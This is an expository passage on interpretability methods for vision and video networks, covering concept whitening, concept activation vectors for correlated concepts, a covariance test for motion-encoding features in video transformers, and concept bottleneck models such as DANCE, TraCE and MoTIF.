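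Chen and colleagues also tested how much the network relies on each axis by shuffling the values along it among the test images and dividing the resulting loss by the original loss. Shuffling the "airplane" axis raised the loss for the class "airfield" but barely affected "bedroom". Whether an axis matches its name still needs checking, because the images with the highest "airplane" values in an early layer mostly showed white or grey objects on a blue background.

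When concepts really do occur together, whitened axes can't measure them exactly, because whitening forces the axes to be uncorrelated. In the toy layer with beards and neckties, the whitened beard axis is proportional to (1, −0.17), so putting a necktie on someone lowers their beard value. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that full decorrelation may be too strict for pairs such as "airplane" and "sky", and suggest grouping the axes and allowing correlation only within each group.

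Later work has relaxed the method in other ways. *Hierarchical Semantic Tree Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Classification* (2023) arranges 21 concepts in a tree and preserves the relation between a general concept and its subtypes. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) whitens the concept values together with the network's remaining activations, and can stop the whitening early to leave some correlation in place. Researchers have also applied the method outside image recognition, for example in *Deep Interpretable Models of Theory of Mind* (2021) and in *Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Classifying Structure and Magnetism in Delafossite Compounds* (2025), which covers crystalline materials.

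A more basic drawback of whitening is that it replaces the network we want to explain with a different one, which may rely on different evidence even if it is equally accurate.

### When directions should overlap

Some concepts are related by meaning, not only by the habits of the people in the photographs. CelebA's attributes include both "no beard" and "goatee", and one would expect their CAVs to point in nearly opposite directions. If the CAVs are perpendicular instead, a step towards "goatee" leaves the projection onto "no beard" unchanged, which makes no sense. Setting $\beta$ below 1 for this pair would help, but the tester would have to decide in advance which overlaps are real.

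The cosine between the two CAVs doesn't show whether their overlap comes from the photographs or from the network. In the toy layer, the network keeps beards and neckties separate, and the cosine is 0.6 because they often occur together in the photographs. The same CAVs could come from photographs in which beards and neckties are unrelated, if the network represents a beard as (0.95, 0.32) and a necktie as (0.32, 0.95). In that network, adding a beard would raise a logit with the gradient (0, 1) by 0.32, but the orthogonal beard CAV, (1, 0), would give a sensitivity of 0 and miss the effect.

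Making two concept directions perpendicular at one layer also doesn't guarantee that changing one will leave the other concept unaffected, because later layers may combine them. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested for this kind of problem in two language models, using sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. Most of the sparse autoencoder features were sensitive to only one concept. But changing the best feature for a concept often affected several concepts in the model's output, even though the features' effects rarely interacted with each other.

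*ICON decomposition*, which shares two authors with the work on beards and neckties, argues that forcing directions apart treats only one symptom of assessing each concept by itself. This criticism applies more to subtraction after training than to the joint method, which fits all the labelled concepts together. But concepts without labels can still contaminate a jointly trained CAV.

### Balanced sets, relative negatives or orthogonal directions

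A tester who suspects that neckties are influencing the beard CAV can also change the example images. One option is a balanced set, in which neckties are equally common among people with and without beards. Another is to use relative negatives, so that the classifier is trained to distinguish people who have only a beard from people who have only a necktie. The table shows the unit-length beard CAV for the two situations that produced the same cosine of 0.6.

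| Method | Separate in the network, correlated in the photographs | Overlapping in the network, uncorrelated in the photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negatives | (0.95, 0.32) | (0.95, 0.32) |
| Balanced set | (1, 0) | (0.95, 0.32) |
| Relative negatives | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Joint orthogonal training | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

In both situations, only the balanced set gives the direction the activations move when someone adds a beard and changes nothing else. It is the best choice for measuring a concept's effect on a prediction, as long as the other differences between the images are balanced too.

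Relative negatives show whether the logit would rise if a beard replaced a necktie. With the gradient (0, 1), the sensitivity is −0.71 in both situations, even though adding a beard doesn't lower the logit in either. An orthogonal direction shows whether the logit responds to a version of "beard" that doesn't overlap with the other listed CAVs. Such a direction is useful for editing one concept without disturbing the others, but it describes the network accurately only if the network represents the concepts separately.

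Balanced sets aren't always possible. *ICON decomposition* examines a network that predicts people's age from brain scans with an average error of 2.89 years. To check whether the network relies on concepts such as sex or income, the researchers drew test sets in which one concept no longer correlated with age and compared the errors with those on matched ordinary sets. For six concepts, the average error changed by less than 0.07 years. They couldn't build a balanced set for employment status because the youngest age groups contained no retired people. The two-way version of the coloured shapes has the same problem.

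Researchers can also train a new network on balanced data. In the same paper, a network distinguished binge drinkers from other people by their brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, where chance is 50%. A new network, trained on data in which sex no longer correlated with drinking, reached 53.3%. The drop supports the suspicion that the original network relied mostly on sex, although the second result comes from a different network trained on a smaller sample.

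### Moving rackets again

Of these remedies, only relative negatives appear to have a published test on correlated video concepts, the tennis experiment by Saha and colleagues. They didn't know how much their network used each concept, so the experiment can't show whether relative negatives separated the concepts correctly. Erogullari and colleagues' work on joint orthogonal training and Chen and colleagues' work on concept whitening used still images.

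Joint training could easily mislead a tester there. In the toy layer for tennis, where the first activation represents the racket's appearance and the second its motion, clips of frozen rackets averaged (3, 0) and clips of moving rackets (3, 1). The two CAVs have a cosine of 0.95, as they should, because both sets of clips show a racket. If joint training rotated both CAVs equally until they were perpendicular, the CAV for a frozen racket would become (0.81, −0.58). A step along it would increase the appearance activation and reduce the motion activation, so a network that relies on both might seem to rely little on the racket's appearance.

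Keeping the frozen racket's CAV fixed and removing the part of the moving racket's CAV that lies along it avoids this. The result is (0, 1), the same direction as the relative CAV, but the padding problem from the tennis test remains.

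## A moving ball: testing whether a feature encodes motion

Apart from any effect of padding, a direction that seems to respond to movement may respond only to the positions an object passes through. Li and colleagues call this the coupling problem and designed a test for it using clips of a white ball on a grey background.

They use "feature" for any single direction in activation space, which could be a CAV, a direction from a sparse autoencoder or one of a token's activations. A feature is static if it depends only on what the current frame shows.

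### Reading speed from positions

Suppose a slow ball and a fast ball, in separate clips, both start in the middle of the picture. Over three frames, the slow ball is at distances 0, 1 and 2 from the middle, and the fast ball is at 0, 2 and 4. A static feature that equals this distance averages 1 over the slow clip and 2 over the fast one. A linear classifier trained on these averages would recover the speed perfectly, although the feature has no information about speed in any single frame.

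*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 on ball clips that may contain this cue. Each ball started near the centre of the floor, within two metres of it in each dimension, and rolled for two thirds of a second at 1 to 7 metres per second. The slowest balls travelled about 0.7 metres and the fastest about 4.7, so the fast ones tended to finish farther out. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues averaged the activations over all positions and time steps and trained linear classifiers on the result. Speed was readable from the earliest layers, but direction became reliably readable only about a third of the way through the network.

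Direction has a similar cue, because a ball that finishes on the right was probably moving right. Joseph and colleagues ran a partial control by training direction classifiers on one half of the frame and testing them on the other. These transferred well only after the one-third point, so by then the information was no longer tied to one part of the picture. But the network might have passed information about where the ball finished to every position, and a classifier that used this would transfer too.

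They also blocked attention to nearby positions and time steps in the layers about a third of the way through the network. The share of variation in direction that a classifier could explain fell from 0.97 to 0.14, while accuracy on ImageNet photographs fell only from 33.7% to 33.1%. This is better evidence that the network computes direction by comparing neighbouring parts of the clip. They report no equivalent experiment for speed.

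*V-JEPA-LM* shows directly that a classifier can detect motion without any motion feature. The image encoder SigLIP processes each frame separately, so no token can encode movement between frames. Yet *V-JEPA-LM* reports that a linear classifier with access to the tokens' positions distinguished normal from half-speed clips 73.5% of the time and forward from reversed clips 65.3% of the time (guessing gives 50%). The same kind of classifier recognised speed from V-JEPA's activations 81 to 85% of the time. For speed, separate frames therefore gave about two thirds of the 85% result's margin over guessing.

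More powerful classifiers make the problem worse, because they can compute the motion themselves. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* tested classifiers on pairs of clips, one physically plausible and one not. A linear classifier on V-JEPA's averaged activations judged both clips correctly in 47.5% of pairs, while a classifier with its own attention layers, which received the full sequence of tokens, did so in 95.0%. Averaging may have destroyed information that V-JEPA had already computed, or the larger classifier may have computed it itself.

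Even if a network encodes direction of motion, a single CAV may capture little of it. Joseph and colleagues edited V-JEPA 2's activations to change the encoded direction to a chosen angle, then measured the error with a separate classifier. The average error was 83 degrees before the edit. It stayed above 50 degrees when they edited along the directions from one to five classifiers, and fell to 12 degrees with twenty. A concept test that moves the activations along one vector could therefore miss most of a motion concept. Because they checked the edit with a classifier instead of the model's own prediction, the result doesn't show whether the model uses direction.

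### Why the ball must sometimes start off-screen

Li and colleagues designed their no-false-positives test so that a static feature could pass only by chance. The ball is the only thing that changes in their clips, so its position determines everything visible in a frame. For each clip, they record the feature's activation at the token that contains the ball's centre, using zero when the centre is outside the picture. They compute the covariance between these activations and a motion profile, such as the ball's speed in each frame. A positive covariance with speed means the activation tends to be higher in frames where the ball is faster.

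A static feature can easily have a nonzero covariance in a single clip. But these covariances cancel out over many clips if the ball's starting position is random, independent of its movement, and allowed to be off-screen.

Suppose the picture is a row of four cells, numbered 0 to 3. The ball has velocity 0 in the first frame and velocity 2 in the second, so it appears in its starting cell and then two cells to the right. A static feature outputs 2 when the ball is in cell 0, 1 when it is in cell 2, and 0 otherwise. With these two frames, the covariance between the feature's activation and the ball's velocity is half the change in activation from the first frame to the second.

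| Starting cell | Activation in frame 1 | Activation in frame 2 | Covariance with velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (off-screen) | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (off-screen) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If all six starts are equally likely, the average covariance is zero. If the ball had to start on-screen, the first two rows would be missing and the average would be −0.25, so the test would wrongly classify this feature as temporal. A feature that outputs the ball's velocity whenever the ball is visible has an average covariance of 0.67 over the same six starts.

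The general proof uses the same idea. Let $\psi(t)$ be the activation in frame $t$ of a clip with $T$ frames, and $\tau(t)$ the motion profile, with average $\bar\tau$. The covariance is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\psi(t)-\bar\psi\big)\big(\tau(t)-\bar\tau\big) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\psi(t)\big(\tau(t)-\bar\tau\big)$$

The two forms are equal because the deviations of $\tau$ from its own average add up to zero. Now keep the movement fixed and average over all starting positions. From one frame to the next, the movement shifts the whole range of possible positions by the same amount. As long as the range extends far enough beyond the screen, the ball is still equally likely to be at any point on the screen in every frame. A static feature depends only on that position, so its average activation is the same number $\mu$ in every frame (in the table, both activation columns average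 0.5). The expected covariance is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[C] = \frac{\mu}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\tau(t)-\bar\tau\big) = 0$$

This holds for each movement separately, and so for any mixture of movements. It doesn't hold for correlation, which divides each covariance by how much the activation and the profile vary within the clip. In the table, the three nonzero covariances would become correlations of 1, −1 and −1, which average −1/3.

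The proof applies only to the expected value, and the average over a finite set of clips will rarely be exactly zero. Li and colleagues therefore use a t-test and flag a feature as temporal if its average covariance differs significantly from zero.

### Up to 92% of axes, but few autoencoder features

They rendered 3,000 clips of 16 frames and used five motion profiles: speed, horizontal velocity, vertical velocity, size of acceleration, and direction. To keep these from varying together, they generated 4,000 candidate movements and chose how often to use each so that the average covariance between any two profiles was close to zero.

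They tested the final layer of each network, first along its axes (the 768 or 1,024 individual activations of a token) and then with features from a sparse autoencoder. They Bonferroni-corrected a threshold of 0.05 for the number of features tested but not for the five profiles, so about 0.25 static features per network could be flagged by chance. This hardly matters when the counts are in the hundreds.

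| Network | Axes flagged | Autoencoder features flagged | Share of autoencoder features with a usable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMAE, fine-tuned on Something-Something v2 | 707 of 768 (92.1%) | 109 of 6,144 (1.8%) | 17% |
| VideoMAE | 540 of 768 (70.3%) | 172 of 6,144 (2.8%) | 30% |
| TimeSformer | 426 of 768 (55.5%) | 13 of 6,144 (0.2%) | 14% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 294 of 1,024 (28.7%) | 62 of 8,192 (0.8%) | 2% |
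| DINOv2 | 0 of 768 | 0 of 6,144 | 0% |

DINOv2 is a useful check because it processes each frame separately and so can't encode motion. But its activations depend on where the ball is, so it could have produced false positives if the starting positions hadn't prevented them.

The autoencoder shares are low partly because the autoencoders were trained on natural video, and most of their features never respond to a ball. In TimeSformer, only 93 of 6,144 features gave a usable result. The last column of the table leaves out the others.

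A flagged axis may still be almost entirely static, since the test checks only whether the feature contains any temporal information. The survey *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) describes earlier work in which TimeSformer encoded more static than dynamic information. This is compatible with the test flagging more than half of TimeSformer's axes. Each token in VideoMAE and V-JEPA 2 spans two frames, so a feature in those networks can be flagged for detecting a small change within one token.

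The results also depend on the layer. The test flagged 83.6% of V-JEPA 2's axes in a middle layer and 28.7% in the last. Joseph and colleagues also found that information about motion and physics peaked in the middle of the networks and declined towards the output. A comparison based only on the last layer makes V-JEPA 2 look less sensitive to motion than it is.

Fine-tuning VideoMAE on Something-Something v2 increased the number of axes flagged for speed from 6 to 352, and for horizontal velocity from 23 to 359. In the other video networks, most flagged axes varied with the size of acceleration. Li and colleagues can't explain why acceleration dominated. They doubt that the test caused it, because in their simulations the test was less sensitive to acceleration than to the other profiles.

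Another possible explanation is that some axes track the frame number. A video transformer needs a way to distinguish earlier frames from later ones, and a feature that outputs 1 in the first frame and 2 in the second isn't static under the definition used in the proof. In the four-cell example, its average covariance with velocity is 1/3. If accelerations are typically larger in some frames than in others, the test could flag such a feature even if it doesn't encode motion. DINOv2 can't reveal this problem because it doesn't receive a frame number. The explanation works less well for horizontal velocity, where leftward and rightward movements should roughly cancel in every frame. Clips of a stationary ball would help test this explanation, because any consistent change in activation across frames couldn't come from the ball's motion.

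### A representation with known contents

Nobody knows which directions in VideoMAE encode motion, so Li and colleagues also built artificial activations. Each was a vector of 768 numbers that combined five directions for the motion profiles, 100 for content that stayed constant within a clip, 50 for the ball's position, and noise.

The test flagged none of 200 directions without motion content. It flagged two of 20 when motion made up 0.001% of a direction's squared length, and all 20 at 0.004% and above. If real networks are similar, a direction needs only a trace of motion to be flagged, which makes the 92.1% for fine-tuned VideoMAE less surprising.

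They then trained an autoencoder on the artificial activations. The test flagged eight of the autoencoder's 6,144 features. On average, these eight had 58% of their squared length in the motion directions, compared with 0.3% for the other features.

However, the simulation doesn't test the argument about off-screen starts. Each position signal received a random plus or minus sign in every clip, so its covariances would have cancelled out wherever the ball started. The DINOv2 results are better evidence on that point.

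### Erasing the flagged features

A feature can pass the test without affecting any prediction. To find out whether the networks use the flagged features, Li and colleagues removed them and measured accuracy on 1,740 clips from Something-Something v2, ten from each class. They subtracted from every token's activations the part that lay in the space spanned by the flagged autoencoder features' directions. For comparison, they removed equal numbers of features that showed little covariance with any profile ("static" in the table) and of randomly chosen features the test hadn't flagged.

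| Network | Features removed | Nothing removed | Flagged removed | Static removed | Random removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned VideoMAE | 109 | 0.629 | 0.572 | 0.602 | 0.602 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 62 | 0.681 | 0.578 | 0.540 | 0.562 |
| TimeSformer | 16 | 0.495 | 0.460 | 0.455 | 0.490 |

Only fine-tuned VideoMAE lost more accuracy from the flagged features than from the static ones, and the gap was 3 points, or about 52 clips. In V-JEPA 2, removing the static features did more damage, by 3.8 points. TimeSformer showed almost no difference. (Its features come from the second-to-last layer, because its prediction uses only a single summary token from the last.)

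Removing the same number of features from each group isn't necessarily a fair comparison. Removing a feature that responds strongly in most clips takes away more than removing one that rarely responds, and one group may have more of these strong features. The "static" features are also just those for which the test found no good evidence of motion, so they may still encode a kind of movement that the ball clips don't contain.

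The overall accuracy includes many classes that a network can recognise from objects and positions, so Li and colleagues also had each network choose between the two classes in 35 pairs that differ mainly in movement, such as pushing something from left to right and from right to left. Removing the flagged features lowered fine-tuned VideoMAE's accuracy from 95.4% to 93.3%, while removing random ones lowered it to 94.5%. V-JEPA 2 started at 95.1% and lost 1.7 points without the flagged features and 2.2 without the random ones.

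They think the networks may not need temporal features for these decisions. The part of the network that makes the final classification could combine static features from several frames, such as "object on the left" early in the clip and "object on the right" later. A classifier trained on an image encoder's output for all the frames does much the same.

The networks may still use motion features. The autoencoders have thousands of features that respond to natural video, and removing 16 to 109 of them may leave others that carry the same information. Kowal and colleagues found such redundancy when they masked one concept at a time in a video transformer. The test could also have missed the features that matter most for hands and household objects.

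Forcing one feature to an extreme value can still change a prediction. When Li and colleagues set one of the flagged features in fine-tuned VideoMAE to a large positive or negative constant in every token, the prediction switched between "spinning, continues" and "spinning, quickly stops" for up to 67% of the tested clips. But some static features in V-JEPA 2 and TimeSformer also switched the prediction for at least half the clips for a pair of opposing classes. The values were far outside the normal range, so the experiment shows that a feature can influence the output but not that it usually does.

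There is clearer evidence that a system can start using motion information it previously ignored. After ordinary training, the video-language system in *V-JEPA-LM* answered questions about relative speed at chance. When its training also included clips altered so that the answer depended on the change, it got 92.8% of them right. The V-JEPA encoder was the same in both cases.

### What a flagged feature may encode

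The test can't identify which motion concept a feature encodes. Suppose the activations contain velocity $v$ along one direction $d_v$ and acceleration $a$ along another, $d_a$. For any number $\alpha$, we can write the same activations in two ways:

$$v\,d_v + a\,d_a = v\,(d_v + \alpha d_a) + (a - \alpha v)\,d_a$$

Velocity has the direction $d_v$ on the left and $d_v + \alpha d_a$ on the right, where the other concept is a mixture of acceleration and velocity. Both sides describe the activations equally well, so the "velocity direction" depends on which other concepts we assume the network has.

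Choosing the feature that varies most strongly with velocity doesn't solve this. Let $d_v$ be (1, 0) and $d_a$ be (1, 1). If velocity has a variance of 1 within the clips and a covariance of −1 with acceleration, the direction that covaries most with velocity is (1, 0) − (1, 1) = (0, −1), which is perpendicular to $d_v$. Balancing the clips removes this effect only for the concepts on the tester's list. Li and colleagues prove that no set of clips can remove it for every possible concept at once.

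The counts also depend on the clips. In a second set, where speed and acceleration rose and fell together, the test flagged 64 of V-JEPA 2's autoencoder features for speed instead of 4. About four fifths of the features flagged for acceleration were also flagged for speed, so a tester who saw only these results might conclude that the network encodes the two together.

The test can also miss temporal features. A feature that responds equally to leftward and rightward movement has no covariance with horizontal velocity if both directions are equally common, although the speed profile might reveal it. A feature for a moving hand may not respond to a white ball, and the test can't detect a feature for increasing brightness in clips where the brightness never changes.

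A tester could apply the test to the CAV for a moving racket if the CAV were a direction in the activations of single tokens. A significant result would rule out a purely static CAV, but the CAV could still mostly represent the racket's appearance, because a little motion content is enough to make the result significant.

Racket clips would be more relevant than the ball clips but harder to design, because a swinging racket turns as well as moves. The general version of the proof requires everything that determines a frame's appearance to have the same distribution in every frame. For a racket that turns only in the plane of the picture, the tester could choose the starting angle at random from the full circle, independently of the starting position and the movement. Every angle would then be equally likely in every frame, just as every visible position is. A real stroke also blurs the racket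 and tilts it towards and away from the camera, so the tilt and blur would need the same distribution in every frame too.

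## Poses, objects and scenes: action recognition models built on concepts

The tests described so far apply to already trained networks. Concept bottleneck models instead base each prediction on scores for named concepts. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues proposed this design for still images in 2020, and researchers have since adapted it to action recognition.

### From concept scores to a class

An encoder, often a finished video network with its last layer removed, turns the clip into a vector of features $x$. A concept layer turns the features into concept scores $z$, and a linear classifier turns the scores into logits $y$:

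$$z = W_C\, x, \qquad y_k = \sum_c W_{k,c}\, z_c$$

The product $W_{k,c}\,z_c$ is the contribution of concept $c$ to class $k$. Suppose a clip shows people playing badminton on an outdoor tennis court.

| Concept | Score | Tennis weight | Contribution to tennis | Badminton weight | Contribution to badminton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead swing | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Racket | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
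| Tennis court | 0.7 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit | | | 3.1 | | 2.1 |

The model predicts tennis, and the table shows that it does so because of the court. If a user sets the court score to zero, the tennis logit falls to 1.7 and the prediction changes to badminton.

The racket contributes 0.9 to both logits, so it does not affect which is higher. An explanation that lists only the contributions to the predicted class would still rank it second.

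### What a score can carry besides its name

With a CAV, the tester estimates how a trained network's output would respond to a small step in the concept's direction. In a bottleneck model, the concepts' contributions add up exactly to the logit, so the tester needs no such estimate. But, as with concept whitening, these contributions explain a new model, not the original one.

The contributions are also exact only for the last layer. They show how much the "racket" score added, but not what in the video produced that score. Researchers call it leakage when the classifier uses information in a score that the score's label doesn't cover.

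Leakage can be too small to notice. Suppose "person standing" scores 0.70 in golf clips and 0.72 in cricket clips, because the score also responds slightly to the colour of the grass. With a weight of 100, this difference changes the logit by 2. Standing would then appear in the explanation as a reason for the prediction, even though it is equally common in both sports.

A long list of concepts makes leakage easier. If the encoder produces two features, $a$ and $b$, and two concept scores equal $a + b$ and $a - b$, the classifier can recover both features from the scores. It can then compute anything a linear classifier could compute directly from the features, whatever the concepts are called. Designers usually add a penalty that pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero, which limits leakage but doesn't rule it out.

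### Movement as a sequence of poses

In *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) present DANCE, a bottleneck model with separate concepts for motion, objects and scenes. They argue that people recognise movements easily but struggle to put them into words, so DANCE shows each motion concept as a moving stick figure.

1. Find moments in each training video where the picture changes a lot, cut a short clip around each, and use a pose estimator to record the positions of the person's joints in every frame.
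2. Group similar pose sequences from all the videos. Each group is one motion concept, and a video gets the label 1 for that concept if any of its clips belongs to the group.
3. Ask GPT-4o, a language model, which objects and places are typical of each action.
4. Label each video for these objects and places with a model that measures how well a phrase matches a video.
5. Freeze the encoder and train three linear concept layers, one for each type of concept, to predict the labels.
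6. Freeze the concept layers and train the final classifier, with a penalty that favours few nonzero weights.

The motion labels are 0 or 1, so the motion layer learns to estimate a probability for each concept. The object and scene labels are similarities. For these, training maximises the cosine similarity between the cubed scores and the cubed labels. Cubing turns labels of 0.9 and 0.3 into 0.729 and 0.027, so the best-matching phrases dominate.

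The table compares DANCE with an ordinary classifier that uses the same encoder and with two bottleneck models that describe motion in words. HAA-100 is a reduced version of HAA500, a dataset of short human actions.

| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | DANCE | Motion described in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| KTH | 89.7% | 91.1% | 87.4% and 89.9% |
| Penn Action | 97.8% | 98.1% | 96.3% and 97.7% |
| HAA-100 | 73.5% | 70.7% | 65.3% and 66.5% |
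| UCF101 | 88.4% | 87.5% | 83.7% and 85.5% |

DANCE's accuracy is at most 2.8 points lower than the ordinary classifier's. Its small gains on KTH and Penn Action may not be meaningful. In experiments for TraCE, a later model, DANCE averaged 91.3% on KTH over five training runs, and the ordinary classifier averaged 91.1%.

Lee and colleagues also asked people which of two explanations better helped them understand a prediction. More than 70% of responses favoured DANCE over each of three alternatives, including the discovered concepts of Kowal and colleagues. In a second study, participants rated out of five how well a motion concept matched the six clips that activated it most. Pose concepts averaged 4.3, those written by experts 3.4 and those written by GPT-4o 2.3.

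The ratings are good evidence that people can recognise a pose concept in the clips. But they can't show whether there is leakage, because all six clips may also share a setting, and the score may depend on that setting.

### A swing score that responds to the court

DANCE uses the pose estimator only to create labels for training. When it classifies a new video, it computes the motion scores from the same features as the object and scene scores. These features come from an encoder that processes the whole picture, so a motion score can reflect the scene even though the stick figures behind the training labels have no background.

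Suppose the encoder produces two features. The first is 1 if the clip shows a swing and 0 if not, plus noise that is equally likely to be +0.5 or −0.5. The second is 1 on a tennis court and 0 elsewhere, without noise. Half of the clips show a swing. Of these, 90% take place on a court, compared with 10% of the others. The linear score that predicts the swing label with the smallest squared error is

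$$z_{\text{swing}} = 0.07 + 0.26\,x_1 + 0.59\,x_2$$

| Clip | Average swing score |
|---|---|
| Swing on a court | 0.93 |
| Court without a swing | 0.66 |
| Swing somewhere else | 0.34 |
| Neither | 0.07 |

The score depends more on the court than on the swing, although all the labels are correct and the swing has its own concept layer. Without the noise, the weights would be 1 and 0. DANCE minimises a different loss, but its training also favours using the background whenever the setting is easier to detect than the movement.

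The object labels can mix concepts before training starts. The labelling model compares each phrase with the whole video, so a tennis video may match "tennis racket" well even if the racket is barely visible.

Lee and colleagues tested DANCE on altered backgrounds, using a version of UCF101 from the earlier work on static bias. In clips of volleyball spiking, a relevant motion concept was still active, but its weight for that class was zero. Changing the weight to 1 corrected 98 errors and introduced one, which raised accuracy from 84.0% to 86.5%. They also report a gain from 77.7% to 82.0% after adjusting the weights for golf and tennis swings, but they don't explain why the starting accuracy was lower.

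This is some evidence that the spiking score doesn't depend entirely on the usual background. But the experiment covers classes with a known problem, and the paper doesn't mention choosing the weights on separate videos, so the gains may be smaller on new videos. The main results also don't show how much the motion scores changed when the backgrounds did. To measure this, a tester could place the same person in front of several backgrounds and compare the swing scores.

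### Trajectories instead of bodies

A pose sequence can't show a ball in flight or a cup being pushed across a table. In TraCE, Lee and colleagues replace poses with trajectories, the paths that points in the picture follow from frame to frame. Three of the five people who wrote DANCE later worked on TraCE.

The researchers first estimate optical flow, which gives the distance and direction that each pixel moves between two frames. They then follow a pixel through a short clip, usually of 16 frames, and list its displacements as a trajectory. If a point moves from (10, 10) to (14, 10) and then to (18, 10), its trajectory is (4, 0), (4, 0). The list doesn't include the starting position or the object's appearance, so a ball and a hand that move the same way have the same trajectory. The researchers keep the 5% of foreground trajectories with the most movement and group similar ones into concepts.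 A video's label for each concept is the share of its trajectories in that group.

The object and scene concepts come from a model that lists what is visible in the training videos, rather than being inferred by GPT-4o from the class names. As in DANCE, all three types of score come from the same frozen features. The table gives accuracies averaged over five training runs with the same encoder. NTU Mutual has five actions between two people, such as hugging. Chiral SSv2 has 32 classes from Something-Something v2, grouped into pairs whose two classes differ in the direction of movement.

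| Dataset | Ordinary classifier | DANCE | TraCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTU Mutual | 99.7% | 97.1% | 97.4% |
| Chiral SSv2 | 86.6% | 81.7% | 84.9% |
| UCF101 | 89.8% | 89.0% | 89.0% |
| KTH | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.8% |

TraCE has its largest lead over DANCE on Chiral SSv2, where many clips show hands and objects but no complete body. Lee and colleagues also checked whether the ten motion concepts that contributed most to a prediction matched movement in the right places. TraCE's concepts covered 63.5% of the marked objects, while DANCE's covered 7.6%. However, they located a TraCE concept by finding trajectories of the same type in the video, which shows where such a movement occurs but not which part of the picture produced the score.

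The 50 participants in a user study preferred TraCE's explanations to DANCE's in at least 93% of responses. The videos came from NTU Mutual and Chiral SSv2, which suit trajectories better than single-body movements. Participants also rated how well concepts matched their clips, giving TraCE's trajectories an average of 4.2 out of 5 and DANCE's poses an average of 2.5, far below the 4.3 in DANCE's own study.

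As a control, participants in this study also saw the same clips with a randomly chosen concept. The average for trajectories fell to 2.7, while the average for poses stayed at about 2.5. So on these videos, people couldn't distinguish the right pose concept from a random one. Lee and colleagues suggest that many of the poses looked alike because the movements were simple and repetitive.

They also tested whether the model's predictions depend on the direction of its motion concepts. They labelled each trajectory concept left, right, up or down and used 572 clips of movements in these directions. TraCE classified 81.1% of the clips correctly. Removing concepts that pointed in the true direction reduced accuracy to 56.9%, while removing the same number that pointed the opposite way raised it slightly, to 82.2%. This shows that the predictions depend on concepts with the right direction. But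 the model did not always predict the reversed direction when the clips ran backwards. It did so in 94% of clips that had shown downward movement, but only 56% of those that had shown upward movement.

### Left and right in a list of objects

TraCE's experiments suggest that information leaks between its concept types. On Chiral SSv2, a version with only object and scene concepts reached 74.6% accuracy. A list of objects and places can't distinguish "pulling something from left to right" from "pulling something from right to left", so a model using only that list would have to guess between the two. Even if it always identified the right pair of classes, its accuracy would be about 50% if both were equally common.

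Unequal class sizes and small visual differences between the paired classes could explain part of the gap, but probably not 25 points. More likely, the object and scene scores carry information about movement from the encoder's features. The version with only trajectory concepts reached 80.7%, so the object and scene scores were nearly as useful for these classes.

Lee and colleagues report one contrary result. When they reversed or rotated the clips, the most active object and scene concepts kept similar meanings, with cosine similarities of 0.81 to 0.98. But a score can change slightly without changing which concepts are most active, and the classifier can still use that change.

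TraCE's concept scores could also leak a lot of information. For UCF101, TraCE computes 1,681 object and scene scores from 768 features. If the scores draw on all the features, the classifier could in principle recover all the information in those features. On Chiral SSv2, limiting each class to an average of 25 concepts reduced accuracy only from 84.2% to 83.8%, while limiting it to five reduced accuracy to 67.7%. The shorter explanations are easier to read, but even a few scores can still leak information.

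To measure how much the three types rely on the same features, the researchers listed the 50 most important features for each type. Trajectories and scenes shared 10 features, and objects and scenes shared 34, compared with about 3 expected by chance. The chance figure is probably too low, because importance was the average size of a feature multiplied by the average size of its weights, so a feature with large values would rank high for every type.

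They then added a penalty for similar weights, much like the one for orthogonal concept directions. The number of features shared by trajectories and scenes fell from 10 to 8, and accuracy rose from 84.2% to 87.8%. In the example with the swing and the court, such a penalty could fix the problem by moving the swing weights towards (1, 0), but not if the encoder had already mixed the swing and the court within single features.

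TraCE has no test with swapped backgrounds. The closest is a version of Chiral SSv2 in which the training and test videos show different kinds of object. TraCE reached 94.4% with trajectory concepts alone, compared with 89.5% for the ordinary classifier. This suggests that the trajectory scores don't depend much on particular objects. However, the encoder had apparently already been trained on Something-Something v2, so only the added layers hadn't been trained on the test objects.

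### Concept scores over time

DANCE and TraCE give each concept one score for the whole video. MoTIF, the model in *Concepts in Motion*, divides the video into short windows, usually of 16 frames, and scores every concept in each window. Its concepts are short phrases, such as "bow" and "shoot". Each score is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the phrase and the window, which come from a model that matches text with pictures.

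MoTIF then applies attention to each concept separately. For a single concept with the score $x_t$ in window $t$, the new score is

$$\tilde{x}_t = \sum_u w_{tu}\, \theta_V x_u, \qquad w_{tu} = \frac{\exp(\theta_Q x_t\, \theta_K x_u)}{\sum_s \exp(\theta_Q x_t\, \theta_K x_s)}$$

where $\theta_Q$, $\theta_K$ and $\theta_V$ are three numbers learned for that concept. In ordinary attention, the new score for "bow" could also draw on "target" and "grass".

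Suppose "bow" has scores of 0, 1 and 2 in three windows, all three learned numbers are 1, and we ignore the signal that marks each window's position. The last window gives most weight to itself and gets a new score of 1.85. The first window weights all three equally and gets a new score of 1, although it shows no bow. A window's new score therefore depends on the other windows as well as its own content. *Concepts in Motion* warns against reading the attention weights without checking whether the concept is present.

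The separation is nearly complete within this step. When the researchers changed one concept's input, the other concepts responded on average 0.14% as strongly as the changed one. In a variant that allows some interaction, the figure was 6.8%.

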